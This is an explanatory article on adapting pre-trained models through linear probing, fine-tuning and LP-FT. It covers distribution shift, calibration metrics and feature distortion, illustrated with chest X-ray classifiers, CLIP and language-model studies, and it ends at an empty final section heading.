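# Adapting pre-trained models to new predictive tasks: overfitting, distribution shift and miscalibration

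## What does it mean to adapt a pre-trained model, and how is its reliability measured?

A pre-trained model is a neural network that developers trained on a large and varied body of data, such as a million photographs or much of the text on the web, before anyone chose a specific task for it. Adapting the model means turning it into a predictor for one task, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or which of four answers to an exam question is right. Labelled examples of such a task are usually scarce and expensive, and a pre-trained model tends to need fewer of them than one trained from scratch.

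The usual measure of success is accuracy on new examples of the task. This does not measure how well the model performs on data unlike the data used to adapt it, or whether the probabilities it gives match how often its answers are correct.

Both gaps show up in a hospital case. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) took two networks pre-trained on ImageNet (everyday photographs sorted by object) and adapted them to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested the networks on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks still ranked patients at these hospitals fairly well, but with the alarm thresholds set at the NIH, they missed almost every Stanford patient with edema (fluid in the lungs).

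### What changes in the model and what stays fixed

Networks of this kind have two parts. In *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, Wu and He (2025) write the predictor as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an input $x$ into a vector of numbers, called its representation or features, and $h$, called the head, turns that vector into an output. In DenseNet-121, one of the two networks in the hospital study, $g$ reduces a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels to 1,024 features, and the head is a single linear layer that computes 14 scores from them. Pre-training supplies $g$. The old head sorted photographs into object classes, which is not the new task, so an untrained head replaces it.

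Linear probing trains only the new head. The pre-trained layers stay fixed, so the features computed from a radiograph don't change, and the task data determine only how much weight each feature gets. For DenseNet-121, this means training 14,350 of about seven million parameters.

Full fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the task data, features and head together. Another option is to train the head first and then the whole network, which *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) recommends and calls LP-FT. Chapagai and colleagues followed that order, making two passes through 76,491 training radiographs for the head alone and then twelve for the whole network.

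Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters and freezes the rest. *EfficientLLM* (2025) separates methods that add new parts from methods that select a subset of the existing weights. Adapters add small layers between the existing ones, and prompt tuning trains a few vectors placed before the input like extra words. LoRA, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as the standard choice for language models, adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Merging this product into the original weights after training lets the adapted model run no slower than the original.

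Prompting involves no training. The user describes the task in the input, perhaps with a few worked examples, and reads the prediction from the output. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave language models an exam question with four options, recorded the probability of each letter, A to D, as the next piece of text, and took the most likely letter as the model's answer. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, can similarly classify an image if the user compares it with a short text for each class and chooses the class whose text is closest. Using a model in this way without training it on examples of the task is called zero-shot prediction.

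A prompted model may have had no training on the task but still have been trained substantially since pre-training. The developers of most chat assistants post-train the base language model, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning. Whether a model has had this further training matters for its calibration, as the numbers below show.

### How the new data can differ

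The adaptation data come from a joint distribution $p(x, y)$ over images $x$ and labels $y$. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from this same distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For the NIH classifier, data from new NIH patients are ID and data from Stanford patients are OOD.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of disease given the image, stays the same. At the NIH, 62% of the test radiographs were taken from back to front, the normal view for a patient who can stand. At Stanford, 84% were taken from front to back, and the median age was 62, compared with 48 at the NIH (Stanford's figures cover only the 202 radiographs with recorded details). If a given shadow implies the same chance of disease in both places, this is only a covariate shift.

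Under label shift, the frequency of disease $p(y)$ changes, but $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of images among patients with or without the disease, stays the same. An enlarged heart appears in 540 of 21,834 NIH test radiographs (2.5%) and in 220 of 720 at Stanford (31%). By Bayes' rule, that difference alone multiplies the odds of disease for any image by about 17. A radiograph with a 10% probability of disease at the NIH would have a probability of about 66% at Stanford, so a classifier still calibrated to the NIH data would give probabilities that are far too low.

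The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same image carries a different label. Wu and He call this concept shift. Software labelled the NIH images by searching radiologists' written reports, whereas panels of three or five radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. Such software makes mistakes that a panel would not. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a Boston hospital report that rules out pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia.

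A model can also rely on a spurious correlation, in which a cue predicts the label in the adaptation data without being part of the disease. For example, a patient has a chest drain because a doctor has already found the problem. A classifier that relies on drains will look excellent at its own hospital but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Rafferty and Rajan list breathing tubes, pacemakers and text printed on the image as other possible cues. They also trained a network that almost always identified which of four public collections an X-ray came from, so the images contain hospital-specific cues that a classifier could use.

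When a model moves between real hospitals, these changes occur together, and it helps to know which are present. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the right remedy depends on the type of shift, because correcting for disease frequency will not undo the effect of a different scanner.

Reasoning can sometimes rule out one type of shift as the only cause of a model's errors. At its NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 flagged 42.4% of the edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% (1 of 121) of those at Stanford. Label shift cannot explain this drop by itself. The share of sick patients that a fixed threshold catches (the sensitivity) depends only on how sick patients look on the radiographs, which label shift does not change. Either edema looked different at Stanford or the label covered different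 cases.

It is not clear how well a model's ranking survives such a move. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosive positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eight shared findings, DenseNet-121 fell only from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan moved a related network, DenseNet161, between the same two sources, and its AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.516. Their thresholds also failed in the opposite direction, mostly with high sensitivity and many false alarms. They tested against software-made labels, while Chapagai and colleagues used radiologists' labels, but noisy labels seem unlikely to explain a fall to near chance. The two studies also differ in training procedure and in the set of findings, and neither isolates the cause.

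### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. The classifier is calibrated if that number matches how often it is right. Write $\hat y$ for the predicted label and $\hat p$ for the confidence; then calibration requires

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

This definition of calibration makes sense only for groups of predictions, because a single answer is either right or wrong and no confidence between 0 and 1 matches either outcome. Ten answers at confidence 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. Lane (2025) uses this example to open *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a survey of 82 measures.

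The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose that 100 predictions fall into two bins. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.65, and 24 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in both bins, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

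Published ECEs are often not comparable because papers calculate them differently. Many use only the class with the highest probability (top-label calibration), while others use the probability of every class. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model...*, average the ECEs of 14 findings, each calculated with 15 bins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use 10 bins and include the probabilities of all four answer options.

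There is also a cheap way to a perfect ECE. If 20% of patients have a disease, a "classifier" that outputs 0.2 for everybody has an ECE of zero and is no help to anyone. *RCProb* (2026) warns of this and recommends reporting a proper scoring rule alongside. A scoring rule gives each probability a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if only the true probabilities make the expected penalty as small as possible. Two such rules are in wide use. For a yes-or-no outcome $o_i$ (1 or 0) and a predicted probability $f_i$, the Brier score is

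$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

The log loss uses $p_{i,y_i}$, the probability that the model gave to the label that turned out to be true:

$$\mathrm{LogLoss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i}.$$

Lower Brier scores and log losses are better. (Some papers sum the Brier score over both classes, which doubles it.) The constant forecast of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50. Suppose another classifier predicts 0.8 for a quarter of the patients and 0 for the rest, and both predictions match the observed frequencies. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.04 and its log loss is 0.13.

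The Brier score and log loss differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.99 and the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9.

These scores reward informative probabilities as well as calibrated ones, so a better score does not prove better calibration. In an example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a Brier score of 0.38 is the sum of 0.005 from miscalibration, 0.025 from grouping together cases with different true risks, and 0.35 from randomness that no model could remove. *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with separate classifiers trained on frozen features, and takes the fine-tuned model's better Brier score as a sign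 of better calibration. But the fine-tuned model also had the higher AUROC, so some or all of the improvement could come from better separation of sick from healthy patients.

### Ranking, and the option to abstain

Two models can rank cases almost equally well but differ greatly in calibration. Seelaboyina and Khan trained the same DenseNet121 on NIH X-rays with two recipes. One gave an AUROC of 0.808 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.390, the other an AUROC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.014.

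They trace the high ECE to a loss function that weighted each positive case in proportion to the finding's rarity. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If 2% of patients have a finding and each of them counts 49 times, the weighted data are half positive, and a model that fits them will output about 0.5 for a patient whose real risk is 2%. The weighting raises every patient's predicted probability without changing how the patients rank.

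Some uses depend only on how a model's confidences rank its predictions. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps by passing the case to a person. Coverage is the fraction of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. In the ECE example, 72 of the 100 predictions are right, and keeping only the 60 confident ones raises accuracy from 0.72 to 0.80. Correcting the confidences from 0.95 to 0.80 and from 0.65 to 0.60 brings the ECE to zero, but the same 60 predictions still rank highest, with the same 12 mistakes.

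*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model with an ideal version that accepts all its correct answers before any wrong one. In the example, the ideal could answer 72 cases without error. Recalibration methods that stretch or squeeze the confidence scale, such as temperature scaling, do little to close the gap between the model and the ideal, because they rarely change the order of the predictions. A better signal of which answers are wrong does help.

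Abstention depends on ranking a model's answers by their chance of being right, whereas AUROC usually measures how well the model ranks patients by their chance of disease. In the hospital study, the ranking of answers was modest but useful. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

### Acting on a probability

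Ranking cases correctly is not enough when someone has to act on a prediction. A decision rule turns a probability into an action, and the right cut-off depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. In medicine, these harms are rarely equal. Rafferty and Rajan give the example of pneumonia, where a miss can delay life-saving treatment and a false alarm means unneeded antibiotics.

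Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 9, and correct decisions have no loss. For a patient with probability $p$ of disease, acting has an expected loss of $1 - p$ and doing nothing has an expected loss of $9p$. Acting has the lower expected loss when $9p > 1 - p$, that is, when $p > 0.1$. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

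The rule minimizes expected loss only if $p$ is the true risk. Suppose a patient's true risk is 0.2 but the model predicts 0.05. Under the rule, we would not act, and the expected loss would be 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 if we acted. The decision is wrong even if the model ranks this patient correctly against every other patient.

Overestimating risk can also cause unnecessary alarms. The weighted training described above, which turns a risk of 2% into 0.5, would set off the alarm for anyone whose real risk exceeds about 0.23%. But much miscalibration is harmless under a given decision rule. For example, a patient whose real risk is 0.9 would still be treated if the model predicted 0.6. Miscalibration changes the decision only when it moves the probability across the threshold, and ECE does not measure this because it averages over the whole scale.

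The same reasoning applies to language models. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) combines a confidence estimate with a policy that answers or abstains, whichever has the lower expected loss. Another option is to tune a cut-off directly on labelled cases without using probabilities, as Chapagai and colleagues did at the NIH. Such a cut-off depends on the conditions under which it was tuned, and after the edema result they advise re-tuning it on a local sample before use.

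### Three failures that can occur separately

An adapted model can overfit, fitting peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new examples from the same distribution. It can also lose accuracy under distribution shift or be miscalibrated. These problems often occur together, but they are distinct and may need different remedies.

A model can be miscalibrated without overfitting or distribution shift. Lane cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, is overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters, which leave little room for memorisation. In a larger-scale example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base language models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.131.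 One of the smaller models, Qwen3 4B, went from 67.7% to 69.8% accuracy and from an ECE of 0.04 to 0.24.

Accuracy can also fall under shift while calibration holds. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP zero-shot on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images with the same classes. Accuracy dropped from 68.3% to 61.9%, but CLIP's confidence fell with it, so ECE barely changed (0.057 and 0.055). CLIP was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's training examples in this test, so it could not have overfitted to them in adaptation.

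The same experiments include fine-tuned versions of CLIP, with five shifted image sets as the OOD test:

| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 0.057 | 58.4% | 0.074 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 0.088 | 57.5% | 0.219 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 0.051 | 59.9% | 0.147 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points, but on the shifted sets it was slightly less accurate than the zero-shot model and had three times the calibration error. LP-FT was more accurate than the zero-shot model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. It was also better calibrated on ImageNet, but its ECE on the shifted sets was twice the zero-shot model's. Checking accuracy on every dataset but calibration only on ImageNet would have missed this increase.

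Overfitting can make a model less accurate even without miscalibration or distribution shift. Suppose a network memorises its training X-rays and scores 100% on them but 80% on new patients from the same hospital, where a network with a shorter training run would have scored 85%. Its confidences are inflated, so its owner corrects them on a separate set of patients to match the 80%. A second hospital has the same kinds of patients and the same scanners, and the network scores 80% there too. With calibrated confidences and no distribution shift, it still misdiagnoses five more patients in every hundred than the network with the shorter training run would have.

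## Why can fine-tuning lower accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Full fine-tuning usually does at least as well as linear probing on ID data but often does worse on OOD data, even though it has more freedom to fit the task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al.) proposes an explanation called feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features along directions that occur in the training data, leaves the other directions unchanged, and fits a single head to the changed features.

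### How the distortion arises

The argument uses the simplest model that has both features and a head. An input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, its features are $Bx$, where $B$ is a matrix with $k$ rows, and the output is $v^\top Bx$. Pre-training supplies the starting matrix $B_0$. Fine-tuning then runs gradient descent on $v$ and $B$ together to reduce the squared error. For one training example $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient with respect to the features is

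$$\nabla_B\,(v^\top B x_i - y_i)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x_i - y_i)\; v\,x_i^\top.$$

Multiplying this matrix by a direction $u$ perpendicular to $x_i$ gives zero. If $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, no update changes $Bu$, so training changes only the features along directions in the training data.

How far the features move during fine-tuning depends on the head. A new head starts out random or at zero, so its first predictions are wrong and the error term in the gradient is large. Gradient descent reduces that error by changing the head and the features at the same time, so part of the change in the features compensates for a head that is still wrong. The final head fits the changed features. But an unfamiliar input also has a component outside the directions covered by the training data, where fine-tuning has not changed the features, and the head gives those unchanged features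 the wrong weight.

Linear probing avoids the mismatch because it leaves the features unchanged in every direction. If the pre-trained features are good, a head that fits the training directions also fits the others.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, so the ideal weights are $w = (1, 1)$. The model has one feature, with direction $B_0 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and its head is a single number $v$. The feature is perfect, since setting $v = \sqrt{2}$ gives the true rule. The only training example is the input $(1, 0)$ with label 1.

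Linear probing keeps $B_0$ fixed and solves $v/\sqrt{2} = 1$, so $v = \sqrt{2}$. The resulting predictor, $vB_0 = (1,1)$, is correct for every input, even though the training data never varied in the second coordinate.

Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and $B = (b_1, b_2)$ together. The training input is zero in its second coordinate, so $b_2$ stays at $1/\sqrt{2}$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the other two numbers follow

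$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(1 - v b_1)\,v.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate. The difference $v^2 - \|B\|^2$ therefore keeps its starting value of $-1$, and since $b_2^2 = 1/2$, $b_1^2 = v^2 + 1/2$. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, at $v \approx 0.88$ and $b_1 \approx 1.13$, which makes the predictor about $(1, 0.62)$. It is exactly right on the training input, but for the input $(0,1)$ it predicts 0.62 when the correct value is 1.

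Stopping earlier would give a worse model, because the second weight, $v/\sqrt{2}$, rises steadily from 0 to 0.62 during training. Starting from a better head does help. If $v$ starts at 1, the second weight ends at 0.80. If $v$ starts at $\sqrt{2}$, the value that linear probing finds, the training error is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. LP-FT therefore starts fine-tuning from the probed head.

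### What the theorem says

Theorem 3.3 of the same paper extends this to any number of dimensions. Let $S^\perp$ be the set of directions perpendicular to all the training inputs, $R_0$ the directions that the pre-trained features respond to, and $w_\star$ the true weights, which an ideal head $v_\star$ produces from ideal features. Then at every time $t$ during fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

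- $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on the OOD data.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the OOD data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how large those data are in the direction where they are smallest. Errors in a direction that never occurs cost nothing.
- $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ measures how far the pre-trained features reach into directions that are missing from the training data. In the example it is $1/\sqrt{2}$.
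- $k$ is the number of features. More features weaken the guarantee.
- $\varphi$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ is aligned with the ideal one, through $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. It is zero if the head starts at $v_\star$.
- $\|w_\star\|$ adjusts the bound for the size of the true weights.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pre-trained features. It is subtracted, so the theorem guarantees nothing once the features are poor.

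One might expect poor features to raise the bound. The proof cannot rule out that errors from pre-training and errors from fine-tuning cancel, although the paper considers this unlikely. In the example, if the OOD data are equally large in all directions, the bound gives a root mean squared error of at least 0.24, and the actual figure is 0.38. (The theorem needs one more input coordinate than the example has; adding an idle one changes neither number.)

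As the pre-trained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On ID data, fine-tuning has lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because no head on frozen features can then fit the task exactly. The result for LP-FT is much weaker, since the paper proves zero OOD error only when the features are perfect, and linear probing alone would be enough in that case.

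### The experiments on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues then compared the three methods on real networks. In one shift the training images are sketches and the test images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. In another the training bears are black bears and sloth bears, and the test bears are brown bears and polar bears. The averages cover six training sets and ten shifted test sets:

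| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Its lead was between 18 and 24 points on DomainNet (the sketch data) and two altered versions of ImageNet, but averaged only about 1.2 points across the other seven shifts, which include the two it did not win. On DomainNet, linear probing was also more accurate on ID data (89.4% against 84.5%), so fine-tuning's lower accuracy on the shifted data did not come with higher ID accuracy.

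Overfitting from training too long does not seem to fully explain fine-tuning's lower accuracy. Even when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen to maximize accuracy on the OOD test data, which nobody can do in practice, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing under the same rule.

They also measured how far the features moved on the animal data. Fine-tuning shifted the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT shifted them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, so the better starting head has a large effect. As predicted, fine-tuning moved ID features farther than OOD features, but only by about 13%, whereas in the linear model the features outside the training directions do not move at all. A complete separation was unlikely because polar bears and black bears look alike in many ways. Still, this measurement alone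 does not show that the mismatch causes the lost accuracy.

The account also predicts that linear probing should lose its advantage when the pre-trained features are worse or the shift is small, and the results matched. With features from an older pre-training method (10 points worse on ImageNet), fine-tuning beat linear probing on the OOD animals by 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also won on CIFAR-10.1, a set of test images collected in almost the same way as the original CIFAR-10, by 92.3% to 82.7%. LP-FT scored 93.5% there, so it helped even where fine-tuning already beat linear probing.

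### Effective robustness

A fine-tuned model can lose its robustness in another sense while its OOD accuracy is still rising. Models that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be more accurate on shifted versions of it as well, so a fair comparison has to allow for ID accuracy. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, did this with a measure called effective robustness. They fitted a line through the ID and OOD accuracies of many ordinary models, after rescaling each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. If $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

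$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)).$$

If ordinary models with 75% ID accuracy have 63% OOD accuracy, a model with the same ID accuracy but 66% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of 3 points.

"The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning" (Andreassen et al., 2021) measured effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than its accuracy on the original test set would suggest. The study fine-tuned pre-trained image models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and took this measurement after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the test sets most similar to the originals, but some remained on the more distant ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random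 weights never showed significant effective robustness. Larger and more varied pre-training data led to higher peaks.

In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy both rose even as the fine-tuned model lost its OOD advantage over an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy. Someone who cared only about OOD accuracy would therefore have been wrong to stop fine-tuning when that advantage peaked.

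Feature distortion cannot fully explain this. Andreassen and colleagues saw the same pattern whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer, and a linear probe on CLIP had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, although zero-shot CLIP had a lot. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, so the new head must be responsible in these cases. Presumably it relies on features that predict the label on ImageNet in particular. None of the remedies Andreassen and colleagues tried kept effective robustness high at high ID accuracy. Soon afterwards, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, which reduces the trade-off.

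The measure also needs a baseline of models that vary in ID accuracy. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), pre-trained models for classifying blood cells all scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on ID data. A line fitted to such a narrow range of scores means little, and the resulting figures only ranked the models in the same order as their OOD scores.

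### Shifts that pre-training cannot help with

Protecting the features is worthwhile only if pre-training helps with the shift at hand. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, investigated which shifts these are. They began with logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and no separate head. If the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ and the weights start at $w_{\text{init}}$, gradient descent ends at

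$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term lies in the directions spanned by the training inputs and depends only on the training data, not on the starting weights. The second is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and training never changes it. Pre-training helps here because the model keeps its pre-trained weights in those perpendicular directions, through the same property of gradients that causes distortion in the two-layer model.

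This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that pre-training can help when the new data contain inputs that could not have come from the training distribution, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs show daylight. It will not help when the new inputs are all of familiar kinds and the problem is a bias in the training data, like the link between chest drains and disease in the hospital example. However the model was pre-trained, it can still reduce its training error by relying on such a bias.

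The researchers tested the rule by altering ImageNet in four ways. Two of the changes introduced nothing new at test time. In one, a colour tint correlated with the class in training but not in testing, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. The remaining two changes introduced either a tint absent from training or upside-down images. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and another pre-trained model in three ways, including LP-FT. Effective robustness was close to zero for the first pair of shifts and substantial for the second. LP-FT therefore does not correct for biased data, whatever its effect on the features.

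Natural shifts follow this pattern less clearly. Among 55 pre-trained models, effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions was higher for images that looked unlike ImageNet than for images that could have come from it. But on ImageNetV2, effective robustness never exceeded 1.80 points, and it was low even for images that a classifier marked as unlike ImageNet. The researchers suggest that ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet more in having harder images than in having new kinds of image.

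Correcting a biased model requires different data, though often not much. Deep Feature Reweighting, proposed by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, retrains only the last layer on data in which every group is equally common. For the X-ray classifier, this would mean four equal groups: sick and healthy patients, each with and without a chest drain. The drain would then no longer predict the disease, so the new head would have to rely on signs of the disease itself. The method can work only if the model's features still contain those signs.

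Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined this method with pre-training to classify satellite images, including images from later years and from regions that were rare in the training data. Each intervention helped, and the combination helped most. Pre-training and the retrained layer corrected errors on mostly different images, as one would expect if they address different failures.

The researchers also tried removing the bias from the data before fine-tuning. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a hair-colour classifier can do well by relying on gender. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole set produced little effective robustness for the group classified least accurately. The researchers then made a set of 64 images by pairing photographs of women with edited copies in which only the hair colour differed. Fine-tuning on this set gave high accuracy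 and much better results for the least accurately classified group, even though the set contained no men. A network trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

The linear model leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers that give real networks most of their power. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to classifiers of any architecture by approximating a short period of training to first order. In their result the features $\phi(x)$ of an input change by

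$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V_0$ the starting head and $\delta_i$ the gap between the label of training example $i$ and the predicted probabilities. $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how much a weight update made for example $i$ also changes the features of $x$. With linear features it depends only on the inner product of $x$ and $x_i$, which gives back the earlier result that perpendicular inputs do not change.

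Linear probing makes $\delta_i$ smaller, as the original account assumed, but Tomihari and Sato found that it also makes the head much larger. On one small language dataset, the head's norm rose from 0.95 to 24.8. When the head is larger, a small change in the features has a larger effect on the output, so training needs to change the features less. The researchers tested this by rescaling the head before fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. LP-FT was also more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on most of the tasks. Linear probing alone performed worse. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 57.7%, compared with 74.7% for full fine-tuning and 76.8% for LP-FT.

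Larger features also reduce distortion, because the head can stay small and the gradient on the features is proportional to the head. If the feature in the two-dimensional example were three times as large, fine-tuning from a zero head would end near $(1, 0.98)$, with almost no distortion. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) similarly predicts that a small new head will leave the features nearly unchanged in some regimes, but adds that full fine-tuning can bring in useful directions that pre-training missed, so keeping the features fixed is not always best. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, finds for a simple class of linear networks that smaller starting weights in the early layers let a network both reuse and refine its features, which helps on tasks that need only some of them.

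Boursier and Flammarion (2026) present the clearest challenge to LP-FT in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They gave a small nonlinear network 20 correct features and a task that required one more. After fine-tuning, they measured distortion by refitting the head to the original task and recording the error. LP-FT distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Its test error was low at first but grew as the network overfitted.

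This happens because linear probing adjusts the head's weights on the 20 old features to compensate for the missing one. Once fine-tuning starts learning the missing feature, those weights have to change back, and the old features shift with them. The theorem for LP-FT assumed perfect features, so it does not cover this case. Training the head much faster than the features throughout, instead of only at the start, left the old features almost intact and gave a much lower test error, but took more passes through the data.

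This experiment used artificial data and test inputs from the training distribution, so it does not refute the gains on the ten image shifts. In those tests, the researchers used validation data to decide when to stop training, and their LP-FT models may have stopped before the damage began. But the experiment does show that in some networks a good starting head only delays distortion. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) likewise reports that LP-FT is generally ineffective for vision transformers when training data is scarce, a situation where overfitting is also likely.

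Results from medicine and neuroscience depend heavily on the pre-trained model. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), which studies models of electrical brain recordings, full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of one model, EEGPT, in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points over all 24. Another model, CBraMod, gained accuracy in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but does not test LP-FT, so overfitting remains a possible explanation.

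Fine-tuning can also make features more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that every model it tested moved up in an overall ranking of robustness and performance. One model had clustered tissue images by the hospital they came from, and not at all by whether they showed cancer, but after fine-tuning it clustered them by biology. The blood-cell study fine-tuned a general image model that had not been trained on blood cells. Fine-tuning on images from one source raised a standard accuracy score on a second source by 0.325, slightly more than the 0.321 gained by fine-tuning on the second source itself. Both cases agree with the original account, which predicts an advantage for frozen features only when those features are good.

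### Language models

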